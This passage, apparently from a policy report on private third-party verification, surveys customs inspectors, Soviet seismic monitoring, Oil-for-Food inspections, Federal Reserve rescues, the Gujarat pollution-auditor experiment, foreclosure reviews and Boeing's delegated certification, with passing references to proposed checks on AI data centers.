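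His model explains who would switch. Splitting cargo is cheap to start but expensive to do on a large scale, while using an export zone requires a costly presence there, or a partner, and is then cheap. Let *t* be the tariff rate, *M* an importer's total imports, *F* the fixed cost of a method and *c* a measure of how fast its other costs rise with the share smuggled. An importer moves from method 1 to method 2 if

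tM > 2√[c₁c₂(F₂ − F₁) / (c₁ − c₂)]

The left side is the total duty at stake. Tighter enforcement raises c₁, which lowers the threshold on the right, so switching becomes worthwhile for more importers. The data fit this, since the shift was greater for goods with high tariffs or large import volumes. If importers had only wanted to avoid inspection delays, the tariff should not have mattered. Some importers may have moved to the zones legally, but the government still lost the duty.

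Yang estimates that the lower thresholds cost the government a net $36.8 million over 15 months. It lost $33.3 million in duty to the export zones and paid $28.0 million for extra inspections, while the small shipments brought in $21.9 million of extra duty. Because the inspection fees exceeded that extra duty, the government would have lost money even if nobody had switched to the zones. The minimum fee was $225, or 45 percent of the value of a $500 shipment. The inspection company earned more from the expansion regardless of its effect on government revenue.

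### Who inspects the inspectors?

An inspection company paid a percentage of a country's imports has a strong reason to want the contract. In Pakistan, investigators alleged that SGS and Cotecna, another Geneva inspection company, had paid commissions to offshore companies linked to Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto and her husband, Asif Ali Zardari, in return for contracts in the 1990s. The couple denied it. A Swiss magistrate found them guilty of money laundering in 2003, but they contested the ruling, which never became final, and Swiss prosecutors closed the case in 2008. Whether or not the allegations were true, a company that reports every shipment accurately could still have bribed a minister to win the contract.

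The WTO's *Agreement on Preshipment Inspection*, negotiated in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, addressed exporters' objections to delays and to private companies second-guessing their prices. It made the governments that hired inspectors responsible for the inspectors' conduct. After an inspection, the company had five working days to issue a "Clean Report of Findings" or explain in writing why it would not. It could reject a price only by comparing it with prices for similar goods exported from the same country at about the same time.

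An exporter who disagreed could complain to an official at the company and, two working days later, ask for independent review. The company and the exporter each chose one member of a three-person panel, and an independent trade expert chaired it. The panel had eight working days to reach a binding decision. The body that runs these reviews dates from 1996, and the *WTO Analytical Index* reports only two settled disputes. Either the companies resolved most complaints themselves or exporters didn't think the procedure was worth using.

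The agreement also required procedures against conflicts of interest, such as an inspector's financial stake in an exporter. But it exempted the inspector's relations with the government that hired it, which is where the alleged bribery in Pakistan took place.

### Seismometers near a Soviet test site

Governments also disagreed about facts that they would not let each other check. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1986 they had still not ratified it, and the Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped testing in August 1985, but the United States declined to join him, partly because, it said, it could not adequately verify a ban.

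In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US non-profit, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and near the American one in Nevada. American seismologists had instruments running in Kazakhstan by July. The NRDC had no official authority and depended entirely on Soviet consent.

A nearby seismometer can detect explosions too small for distant stations to distinguish from background noise. It can also show how well the local rock carries seismic waves, which was central to the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. Suppose an explosion in Kazakhstan registers 0.4 magnitude units higher than one of the same yield in Nevada, and that magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. An analyst who used the Nevada relation between magnitude and yield would overestimate the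 yield of a Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 3.4, so a legal 150-kiloton test would appear to be more than 500 kilotons.

The stations could not prove that the Soviet Union had obeyed the limit in the past or that it was not testing somewhere else. Seismic waves alone also cannot distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. The most serious weakness was that the Soviet Union could have the stations switched off. It did so during its tests when it resumed testing in February 1987, so the stations could not measure the explosions that mattered most.

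The NRDC also wanted a test ban, which gave it a stake in showing that verification was possible. This was less worrying because scientists on both sides had the recordings and could check each other's analysis. Neither side had to open its weapons program to inspectors, and proposals for checks on AI data centers also try to avoid that kind of access.

In August and September 1988, the two governments then let each other's experts measure the yield of a nuclear test at their own sites. The US government favored burying a cable near the bomb and calculating the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed it. In 1990 the two countries signed a new verification protocol, which allowed such measurements and seismic monitoring for larger tests, and the 1974 treaty entered into force that December. Gorbachev's wider policy and official negotiations did more to bring this about than the private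 project, but the project had shown that the Soviet Union would let American scientists run instruments near its most secret sites, which many people in Washington had doubted.

### Inspecting Iraq's oil and imports

The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme put private inspectors in a much harder position. The Security Council banned most trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and ordinary Iraqis suffered badly. From December 1996 the program let Iraq sell oil and spend part of the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods. Oil buyers paid into an account controlled by the UN, which used it to pay Iraq's suppliers, but Iraq chose both the buyers and the suppliers.

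The UN had the legal mandate but no inspection staff of its own to cover Iraq's terminals and borders. It hired Saybolt, a Dutch company, to measure the oil leaving approved export points. Lloyd's Register, a British company, checked goods arriving at approved entry points until early 1999, when Cotecna took over. The UN was the client of all three companies, and their fees came out of Iraq's oil revenue.

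The UN paid a supplier only after the goods inspectors confirmed that the shipment had arrived and matched its documents, which gave the inspectors real power over suppliers within the program. But they could not stop or search goods that entered Iraq outside the program, and Saybolt did not cover oil that left by other routes, such as trucks to Jordan and Turkey or the pipeline to Syria. Unlike a customs inspector, Cotecna was also not responsible for judging whether a price was fair.

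Iraq exploited this last gap. For goods worth $1 million, for example, Iraq would agree to pay $1.1 million, and the supplier would secretly return the extra $100,000. The goods and papers were in order, so the inspector approved them and the UN paid the full price, including the kickback. UN staff did review prices, and by the UN's account they reported about 70 suspicious contracts to the Security Council's sanctions committee, which blocked none of them over price.

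In 2004 the UN appointed an inquiry into the Oil-for-Food program, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. It concluded that Iraq had collected about $1.8 billion through the program, mostly in kickbacks on goods and the rest in illegal surcharges on oil. More than 2,000 companies made these payments, some perhaps without knowing it. Iraq earned several times as much by smuggling oil outside the program, and Security Council members knew about much of this trade and tolerated it. Better work by the inspection companies under their existing contracts would have caught very little of this.

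The inspections were also abused directly. In 2001 the tanker *Essex* twice took on extra oil after Saybolt's inspectors had certified its cargo. The UN learned of this when the captain reported it. A US Senate subcommittee later published documents indicating that Iraq had paid a Saybolt inspector more than $100,000.

Volcker's inquiry found that the UN had broken its own rules on competitive bidding when it hired Saybolt and Lloyd's Register in 1996. A UN official had worked with British diplomats to steer the goods contract to Lloyd's, although a French company had bid less. A UN procurement officer, Alexander Yakovlev, had also tried to get a bribe from SGS, a bidder for the oil contract, but the inquiry found no evidence that SGS paid.

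Cotecna won its contract in 1998 as the lowest bidder, when Swiss authorities were already investigating its business in Pakistan. It had employed Kojo Annan, the son of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, and concealed that it kept paying him for years afterward. The inquiry found no evidence that the secretary-general had influenced the award. But it criticized him for accepting a brief internal review after the press reported the connection in January 1999, and thought a proper investigation would probably have prevented the contract's renewal. Cotecna kept the work until the program ended in November 2003.

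## 1998–2023: Central banks convene and hire financial firms

The UN paid inspectors to watch Iraq's trade and could set their duties by contract. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had no contract to offer when it needed a much bigger favor from private firms in September 1998. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a Connecticut hedge fund, was days from failing. The Fed had no authority over hedge funds, which invest for wealthy clients, often with borrowed money, but it could invite LTCM's creditors to a meeting.

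That was useful because LTCM's more than 75 lenders and trading partners would all suffer if they seized and sold its assets at once, and any firm that waited while the others sold would suffer more. Bankruptcy normally stops creditors from seizing assets, but *Some Lessons on the Rescue of Long-Term Capital Management* (Haubrich, 2007) explains that the law exempted holders of derivatives contracts, which LTCM had in huge numbers. No bank wanted to pay alone for a rescue that would also benefit its rivals. When an official brings the creditors together, each can promise to pay on condition that the others do.

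### The creditors take over LTCM

LTCM looked for unusual gaps between related interest rates and bet that they would close. New York Fed president William J. McDonough told Congress that this strategy had earned more than 40 percent in both 1995 and 1996 (*Statement by William J. McDonough*, 1998). When Russia devalued the ruble and suspended debt payments in August 1998, investors everywhere rushed into safe assets and the gaps widened. Bets that LTCM had expected to offset one another all lost money at once. By the end of August, the fund had lost 52 percent for the year.

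On September 20, officials from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited the fund and learned that its positions were far larger than other traders imagined. They had to rely on the partners' account. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000) that the Fed neither examined the books nor analyzed the figures independently, because it had no jurisdiction. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had jurisdiction, but its auditors arrived several days later. As in the Panic of 1907, the bankers deciding whether to put up money did most of the checking.

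The New York Fed invited Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan to an early meeting on September 22, and UBS soon joined them. Two teams of bankers studied whether firms could take LTCM's bond and share positions onto their books, and concluded they could not. A third team drafted a plan for the creditors to invest in the fund together. By McDonough's account, Fed officials attended the meetings but took no part in setting terms, and nobody offered public money or a guarantee.

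The next morning Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, the insurer American International Group (AIG) and Goldman Sachs made a rival bid of $250 million for the fund's assets, and planned to put $4 billion into the partnership that would hold them. McDonough suspended the consortium's talks to let LTCM consider the offer, which arrived at about 11:30 and expired an hour later. LTCM's officials said they needed their investors' approval and could not get it in time.

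Kevin Dowd, a critic of the rescue whom Haubrich quotes, presumed that the partners turned Buffett down because they expected better terms from the consortium. They did have a motive, since the creditors eventually paid about $3.6 billion for 90 percent of the fund, which valued the old owners' remaining 10 percent at roughly $400 million, compared with Buffett's $250 million. But McDonough testified that he had told LTCM the consortium might never come together and had nudged it toward Buffett's offer. Haubrich also cites Roger Lowenstein's account, in which the bidders had drafted their offer for the management company, which did not own the portfolio. The deadline and the drafting could have defeated the bid whatever the partners wanted. Goldman belonged to both groups and had a stake in either outcome.

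With Buffett out, the consortium was the only plan left, and 14 firms agreed to it that evening. Eleven put in about $300 million each, Société Générale about $125 million, and Paribas and Lehman Brothers about $100 million each. Bear Stearns, which was LTCM's main broker, and Crédit Agricole declined. Six of the 14 sent executives to oversee the fund and kept paying them so that LTCM would not have to. The old managers stayed on for a 1 percent annual fee and 15 percent of any gains above a set return. LTCM returned the last of the consortium's money in December 1999, well before the three-year term ended, and then wound down.

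Bernanke (2007) credited the rescue to the Fed's credibility with large financial firms. The Fed also had some power over these firms. It supervised three of the 14, and at least ten had applications, including mergers, that needed its approval then or later. GAO found no evidence of direct pressure, but thought that a call from the Fed might have put indirect pressure on the creditors. A firm could refuse, as Bear Stearns did, although the Fed did not supervise it.

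### Moral hazard

Moral hazard arises when someone gains from taking a risk but does not bear the full loss if it goes wrong. LTCM's owners lost nearly everything, so the worry was mainly about its lenders, who would have less reason to be careful if they expected the Fed to organize a rescue. The fund's partners, who included two Nobel laureates and a former Fed vice chairman, had impressed the lenders. GAO found that the lenders had let the fund trade without an initial deposit and had done little checking of their own.

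Fed officials disagreed about how much the rescue increased moral hazard. Chairman Alan Greenspan saw no significant increase, since no public money was involved. McDonough conceded that there was some but thought the rescue justified it. Greenspan guessed that the chance of severe disruption without a rescue was well below 50 percent, but still too high to ignore.

Furfine (2001), in *The costs and benefits of moral suasion*, looked for evidence in the rates banks charged each other. He searched records of the Fed's payment system for round sums that one bank sent to another and got back the next day with a little extra. If a bank sent $10 million and received $10,001,527.78, he counted it as an overnight loan at 5.5 percent. He identified 781,675 loans from 1998 this way.

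The nine large commercial banks in the consortium borrowed less as the crisis peaked, but they lent more, so other banks were probably not refusing to lend to them. The market did not seem to expect them to fail. This is only a partial argument against the rescue, because McDonough mainly feared that markets would stop working and hurt firms that had never dealt with LTCM.

After the rescue, large banks with no exposure to LTCM borrowed more cheaply than before the crisis. Investors may have decided that the Fed would protect any big bank. They may also have been relieved to learn which banks had avoided LTCM. Furfine's data cannot separate the two explanations.

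Ten years later the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the Fed should have let LTCM's lenders take their losses as a warning, even if that caused a recession. The New Republic's *Is Long-term Capital To Blame For Today's Crisis?* disputes his argument. A reply published by the Council on Foreign Relations objects more convincingly that if LTCM's failure had endangered a large regulated bank, officials would probably have saved the bank, and lenders would have learned to expect rescues anyway.

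Hassdorf objects that central bankers belong to the same high-finance community as the people they rescue and too readily accept that a firm is too big to fail. This is a good reason to have someone else review such decisions, though it does not show that the 1998 decision was wrong. GAO's answers came 17 months after the event. Federal Reserve History's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* suggests a permanent mechanism for handling such failures, so that the Fed does not have to arrange private deals at the last minute. No such mechanism existed when Lehman Brothers ran out of cash in 2008.

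### The Lehman weekend

By then Wall Street had a more generous precedent. In March 2008 the New York Fed had helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. The New York Fed lent $29 billion to a new company, Maiden Lane, which bought $30 billion of Bear's hardest-to-sell assets. JPMorgan lent the other $1 billion and would take the first losses.

When Lehman, another investment bank, faced a run that September, the New York Fed wanted bankers to expect to put up the money themselves, as they had for LTCM, rather than count on government help like that given for Bear Stearns. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas 2010), an investigation for the bankruptcy court, describes a plan that New York Fed staff drafted on September 10. They would summon the banks with no more than two hours' notice and give them until markets opened in Asia on Sunday night, New York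 time. The Fed would decide how much it was willing to lend but keep this secret, to encourage the banks to pay. On Friday, September 12, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the assembled chief executives that the government would not contribute any money. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission thought most of them probably saw this as a bargaining position.

The British bank Barclays wanted to buy Lehman without its worst assets. According to Paulson, the other banks agreed to provide at least $20 billion to finance those assets, although some resented subsidizing a competitor's bargain. But *September 2008*, by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, says the consortium failed to agree on a rescue. The banks may have been ready to finance a sale to Barclays but had no agreed plan for saving Lehman without a buyer.

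The sale to Barclays failed because Lehman's customers needed a guarantee that its trades would be honored until the purchase was complete, and no one provided one. The New York Fed asked Barclays to do so, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns, but British rules required Barclays to hold a shareholder vote first. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, estimates that this would have taken a month or two. Britain's Financial Services Authority would not waive the vote, and it also feared that Lehman's losses could weaken a bank on which the British payment system depended. The American banks had offered money, but they could not grant the waiver. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, blamed the British government and said the Fed could not give the guarantee itself because it could only make secured loans. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15.

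### Did the Fed lack authority?

The Fed could lend to a firm like Lehman in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the loan was secured to its satisfaction. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, later maintained that Lehman had too little collateral, so that a rescue would have been illegal. Ball disagrees. He values Lehman's assets at about $570 billion, roughly equal to its liabilities, and considers an extreme run in which it has to repay everything except its long-term debt:

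cash needed = $570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion

Lehman could have pledged all $570 billion of its assets for that loan, which would have covered the Fed unless the assets lost more than a fifth of their value. Ball thinks that in practice $88 billion would have kept the firm open for weeks or months. He counts at least $131 billion of assets that Lehman could have pledged to an existing Fed lending program, but the Fed restricted its access.

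The bankers who met at the New York Fed doubted Lehman's valuations, particularly of real estate. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told the FCIC that he still did not know whether Lehman had been solvent. Bernanke argued that customers would have kept fleeing, so a loan would have cost taxpayers tens of billions of dollars without saving Lehman. *Let's Put the Lehman Bailout Debate to Rest*, a column for investment advisers in Financial Advisor, rejects almost all the claims made in favor of a rescue.

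Ball's evidence is strongest on what officials were thinking at the time. He found little discussion of Lehman's collateral in the records and none of the legal limit on lending. When the FCIC asked Bernanke for the size of the shortfall, he did not give a figure. In his first public explanation, eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke had said that investors had time to prepare, a statement he later regretted as misleading. Ball concludes that politics mattered, that officials underestimated the damage, and that the Fed deferred to Paulson although the decision was legally its own.

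Paulson had less power than the Fed because the Treasury could not yet put capital into a failing firm. Whether the Fed could legally lend to Lehman depended on the value of Lehman's collateral, and Ball found no sign that anyone had worked out that value. It is harder to say whether a loan would have saved Lehman or only postponed its failure.

### Hiring BlackRock

The Bear Stearns rescue left the New York Fed responsible for $30 billion of mortgage-related assets. It had the money and the legal power to hold them but few staff who could value or sell them, so it hired BlackRock, a large New York asset manager, without competitive bidding. The contract was worth about $71 million over three years. Later in 2008 the New York Fed gave BlackRock two more portfolios to manage, Maiden Lane II and III, which held mortgage securities connected to its rescue of AIG.

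BlackRock also managed money for clients who might own or want to buy the same kinds of securities. An employee who knew what the Fed planned to sell could help those clients profit at the public's expense. The usual remedy is an information barrier, which separates staff and restricts access to files so that people trading for clients cannot learn what those working for the Fed know. But the company's owners still have a financial interest in both businesses.

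In 2011 GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, audited the Fed's crisis contracts. It counted 103, worth $659 million, between mid-2007 and mid-2010. The Reserve Banks had awarded eight of the ten largest without competition, mainly because the work was urgent. The New York Fed had no comprehensive policy for identifying its contractors' conflicts of interest and had relied on contract terms and site visits to control them. GAO recommended clearer rules on conflicts and competition. It did not find that BlackRock had misused the Fed's information.

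All three Maiden Lane companies repaid their loans from the Fed with interest in 2012. This was a good result for the public, but it is weak evidence of how well BlackRock did its job, because the mortgage market had recovered and the Fed was able to wait.

The Fed turned to BlackRock again in March 2020, when the pandemic froze the corporate bond market. Without taking bids, the Fed hired the firm to run its first purchases of corporate bonds and of exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that held them, saying it would seek competing bids later. The conflict of interest was more obvious this time because BlackRock was the largest manager of such funds. The contract therefore paid BlackRock nothing for managing the Fed's ETFs and required it to return any fees it earned from the Fed's investments in BlackRock's own funds. The Fed also published the contract and its individual purchases.

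Nearly half of the Fed's first ETF purchases went into BlackRock's funds. BlackRock had about that share of the market, so this does not prove favoritism. BlackRock returned the fees from these purchases, but it still benefited from the Fed's support for the market in its products. The Fed had announced that it could buy up to $750 billion of bonds and ETFs, but it bought only about $14 billion. Borrowing became easier for companies before the Fed had bought anything. BlackRock supplied the staff and systems to make the purchases, but the Fed's promise to buy probably did more to calm the market.

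### The First Republic deposits

In March 2023 big banks again tried to stop a run with their own money. After Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, customers began to leave First Republic, a San Francisco bank whose wealthy clients often held more than the $250,000 that federal insurance covered. On March 16, with encouragement from Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, eleven banks put $30 billion of uninsured deposits into First Republic. Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo contributed $5 billion each, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $2.5 billion each, and five others $1 billion each. They promised to leave the money there for at least 120 days.

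First Republic's deposits fell from about $176 billion at the end of 2022 to about $104 billion at the end of March 2023, including the $30 billion from the eleven banks. Other depositors had therefore withdrawn about $102 billion, more than three times what the banks put in. First Republic covered the gap by borrowing at higher interest rates than it earned on its old mortgages.

A deposit is a debt to the depositor, so the $30 billion gave First Republic cash but could not absorb its losses. Because interest rates had risen, its mortgages were worth about $19 billion less than it had recorded, which exceeded its shareholders' equity of about $17 billion. Selling the mortgages to repay depositors would have wiped out the equity.

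The 1998 consortium had bought equity, which could absorb further losses. Its members were also the creditors who might have started the run, and owning the fund gave them little reason to seize its assets. They could reduce its positions gradually, and markets recovered with help from Fed interest rate cuts that autumn. Private money was enough when it covered the losses, came from the people most likely to leave, and bought control. Lehman's rescuers had agreed to finance its bad assets, but the deal still needed a guarantor for its trades. At First Republic, the eleven banks could promise to keep their own deposits there but could not stop other depositors from leaving.

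First Republic revealed its deposit losses on April 24, and its share price fell by about half the next day. On May 1 California's regulator closed the bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) sold it to JPMorgan, which repaid the other ten banks' March deposits. JPMorgan had helped organize those deposits to try to save First Republic and had advised the bank on its options. The FDIC had asked for competing bids, which gave it some protection against a low price, but it still expected the failure to cost its insurance fund about $13 billion.

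## 2009–2020: Evidence on whether paid checkers report honestly

JPMorgan's several roles at First Republic were public, but a paid checker's conflict of interest is harder to see because few readers of a report can tell whether the checker shaded the result or even did the work. Economists measured this in an experiment with pollution auditors in India that began in 2009. Two American cases from the same period, a review of bank foreclosures and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, had higher stakes, but the evidence from them is less clear.

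### When does honesty pay?

An auditor who reports something bad about a client may lose the client. An auditor who lies may get caught. If money is all that counts, honest reporting pays when

p × P > q × F

Here *p* is the chance that someone catches a false report, and *P* is the penalty. *q* is the chance that the auditor loses the client's future business because of an adverse report, and *F* is the value of that business.

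In a hypothetical example, regulators catch 5 percent of false reports and fine the auditor 100,000 for each, so a false report has an expected cost of 5,000. An honest adverse report carries a 50 percent chance of losing 40,000 in later fees, an expected cost of 20,000, so the auditor does better by lying.

A regulator could assign auditors at random, so that a company cannot drop one whose report it dislikes, and re-check 20 percent of the reports. The table shows these two changes separately.

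| Invented example | Expected penalty for lying | Expected fees lost by honesty | What pays |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Company chooses, 5% caught | 5,000 | 20,000 | Lying, by 15,000 |
| Company chooses, 20% caught | 20,000 | 20,000 | Neither |
| Random assignment, 5% caught | 5,000 | 0 | Honesty, by 5,000 |
| Random assignment, 20% caught | 20,000 | 0 | Honesty, by 20,000 |

Random assignment may not be enough by itself, because the formula leaves out two temptations. The company might offer a bribe, *b*, and an auditor who makes up the results saves the cost of measuring, *c*. Honesty then requires p × P > q × F + b + c. If skipping the measurements saves 10,000, a randomly assigned auditor with a 5 percent chance of getting caught will lie. At a 20 percent re-check rate, honesty pays unless the bribe exceeds 10,000.

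The example also assumes that every re-check of a false report exposes the lie and that the regulator always collects the fine, which overstates how well regulators do. Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If they are right, changing the payoffs might achieve little.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

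In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

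Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they and the board changed the system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

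- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves re-measured a random 20 percent of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

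Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling auditors in advance. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the re-checks found that 59 percent did. Of the auditors' particulate readings, 73 percent were just below the limit, at three-quarters of it or more, compared with 19 percent of the re-check readings. Honest mistakes would not cluster just below the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

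The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This result is also decent evidence against the view that auditors cannot help being biased, at least in work as simple as taking pollution readings.

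About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than plants in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

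The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because only the worst polluters cleaned up. This fits how the board punished violations, which left plants slightly over the limit with little to fear from an honest auditor. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

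Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the researchers could not measure how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries, and that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. This estimate rests mostly on assumptions about the harm from pollution that could easily be wrong.

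### What India adopted

In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives neither auditors nor regulators any choice. Plants pay a fixed price. Governments do not usually change their rules because of an experiment, but Gujarat's did so after helping to run one.

The national version is less convincing. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued Environment Audit Rules in August 2025 that call for auditors to be assigned at random, but the rules also list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties. They ban gifts and financial ties between the auditor and the audited business, yet leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. If owners can pick and pay their auditors, the auditors again have a reason to report what the owners want.

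The government turned to private auditors because it was short of staff. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. A former head of Bihar's board told the outlet that auditors could supply information about violations, but the authorities would still have to act on it. The Gujarat results support his point, because plants responded only where they expected punishment.

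### Would it work in an emergency?

Gujarat had several things that an emergency usually lacks. It had dozens of certified audit firms, and more of them volunteered than the experiment could use. Engineering colleges were able to repeat the auditors' measurements. Each pollutant had a numerical limit and a standard method of measurement, so an auditor's reading could be compared directly with the re-check. The arrangement also ran for two years, long enough for auditors to learn that their readings really were being re-checked.

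When Benjamin Strong examined the Trust Company of America's books overnight in 1907, a re-check ten days later would have come too late to be useful. Random assignment also does less to keep checkers honest when only two or three firms can do the job, because the checker and the company know they will probably meet again, and the checker may hope to sell the company other services. In the invented example, an assigned auditor who still expects to lose 20,000 of other business by being honest is back to breaking even, despite the 20 percent re-checks. Complicated work adds to the problem because a new checker needs time to learn the client's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such settings, but these would also give the checker and the company more time to become friendly.

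Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrating the market in a few well-known firms can help, since such firms may guard their reputations more carefully. But they point out that a few large agencies rated mortgage securities in the United States before the 2008 crisis, and their ratings were still unreliable.

Still, parts of the Gujarat design would work in an emergency if someone set them up beforehand. A government could agree on fees and choose the checkers before it needs them, and pay them from a fund so that the checked companies can't withhold payment. Proposals for private AI verifiers also include this kind of fund. If checkers have to keep their data, their work can be re-checked after the emergency. That would be too late to correct the first decision, but checkers who expect a re-check have more reason to report honestly. This works only if the penalty still deters them months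 later, and a government that badly needs the same two firms next time may be reluctant to impose one.

### Banks hire consultants to review their foreclosures

In September 2010 allegations emerged that American mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and carry out foreclosures, had been signing court documents without checking them. The following April, federal regulators ordered 14 of the largest servicers, most of them banks or bank subsidiaries, to hire outside consultants. The consultants would look for borrowers who had lost money through errors in foreclosures during 2009 and 2010, and the servicers would compensate those borrowers. About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible.

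The servicers proposed the consultants and paid them, an arrangement similar to the one in Gujarat before the experiment. Regulators vetted the consultants for independence and approved their contracts, but the vetting did not catch everything. In May 2012, a year after the orders, one regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), dismissed a consultant over concerns about its independence. Only seven consulting and accounting firms supplied the teams for all 14 reviews.

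GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) describes a review that kept growing. A loan file could run to more than 2,000 pages and take up to 50 hours to review. One consultant had about 2,600 test questions for its reviewers, and another had 16,000. Regulators issued 29 pieces of joint guidance during the work, between May 2011 and October 2012, and extended the deadline for borrowers' requests three times. By December 2012, consultants had more than 800,000 loans to review.

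The most serious of GAO's findings concerns sampling. Nobody could read every file, so the consultants sampled categories of loans and were supposed to look further where they found errors. Regulators told them to aim for a margin of error of 3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, but did not tell them what error rate to expect. That omission makes a big difference to the size of the sample. A consultant who expects no errors needs only enough loans to rule out a 3 percent error rate:

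0.97ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 99

A consultant who expects errors in 10 percent of loans, and wants to estimate the rate to within 3 points, needs

n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 384

Eight of the 14 reviews assumed no errors, three assumed an error rate of 3 percent and three assumed 10 percent. As a result, some consultants sampled about 100 loans in each category and others about 370. Assuming no errors was odd, since regulators had ordered the reviews because they had found problems.

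The consultants also differed on when to investigate further. GAO describes one that would do so after a single error and another that would wait for five. If 1 percent of the loans in a category contained errors, the first consultant would investigate further about 63 percent of the time with a sample of 100 loans, and the second about 31 percent of the time with a sample of 370. A borrower's chance of compensation therefore depended partly on which consultant her servicer had hired, although one of the regulators' goals was to treat similar borrowers alike. OCC staff admitted to GAO that they had missed some of these differences when they approved the plans.

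The samples were not much use for judging the servicers either. Only one of the 14 reviews had a sample designed to estimate error rates for particular states, and some consultants took as few as one to five loans from a state. Regulators replied that their aim had been to find harmed borrowers rather than to calculate error rates. GAO thought a better design could have done both.

In January 2013 the regulators ended most of the reviews through agreements with 11 of the 14 servicers, covering nearly 90 percent of the eligible borrowers. The servicers would instead provide about $3.4 billion in cash payments and $5.4 billion in other help, such as easier loan terms. They would sort borrowers into categories and pay them between a few hundred dollars and $125,000, without anyone determining whether a particular borrower had suffered a loss. The regulators cited delays and the cost of the reviews,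 among other reasons. The consultants' fees reportedly approached $2 billion, which would be more than half of what borrowers got in cash.

This evidence does not show that the consultants lied to please the banks, because GAO did not re-check their findings as the Gujarat colleges re-checked readings. The consultants also had conflicting incentives. Finding harmed borrowers would cost their client money, but consultants who charge for their time earn more from a long and complicated review. GAO did find that the regulators had handed out the work before deciding how it should be done and had no objective way to monitor it, problems that random assignment and pooled pay would not have fixed.

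### Boeing employees act for the aviation regulator

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate aircraft certification work to private people. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who act on the FAA's behalf. They check designs and test results against safety rules and can approve many of them. The FAA decides how much to delegate and supervises the unit. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had roughly 45.

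When the checker is an employee, their career replaces the client's future fees in the inequality at the start. A Boeing engineer who annoys a manager over a delayed aircraft has only one employer, whereas an outside auditor who loses one client may have others.

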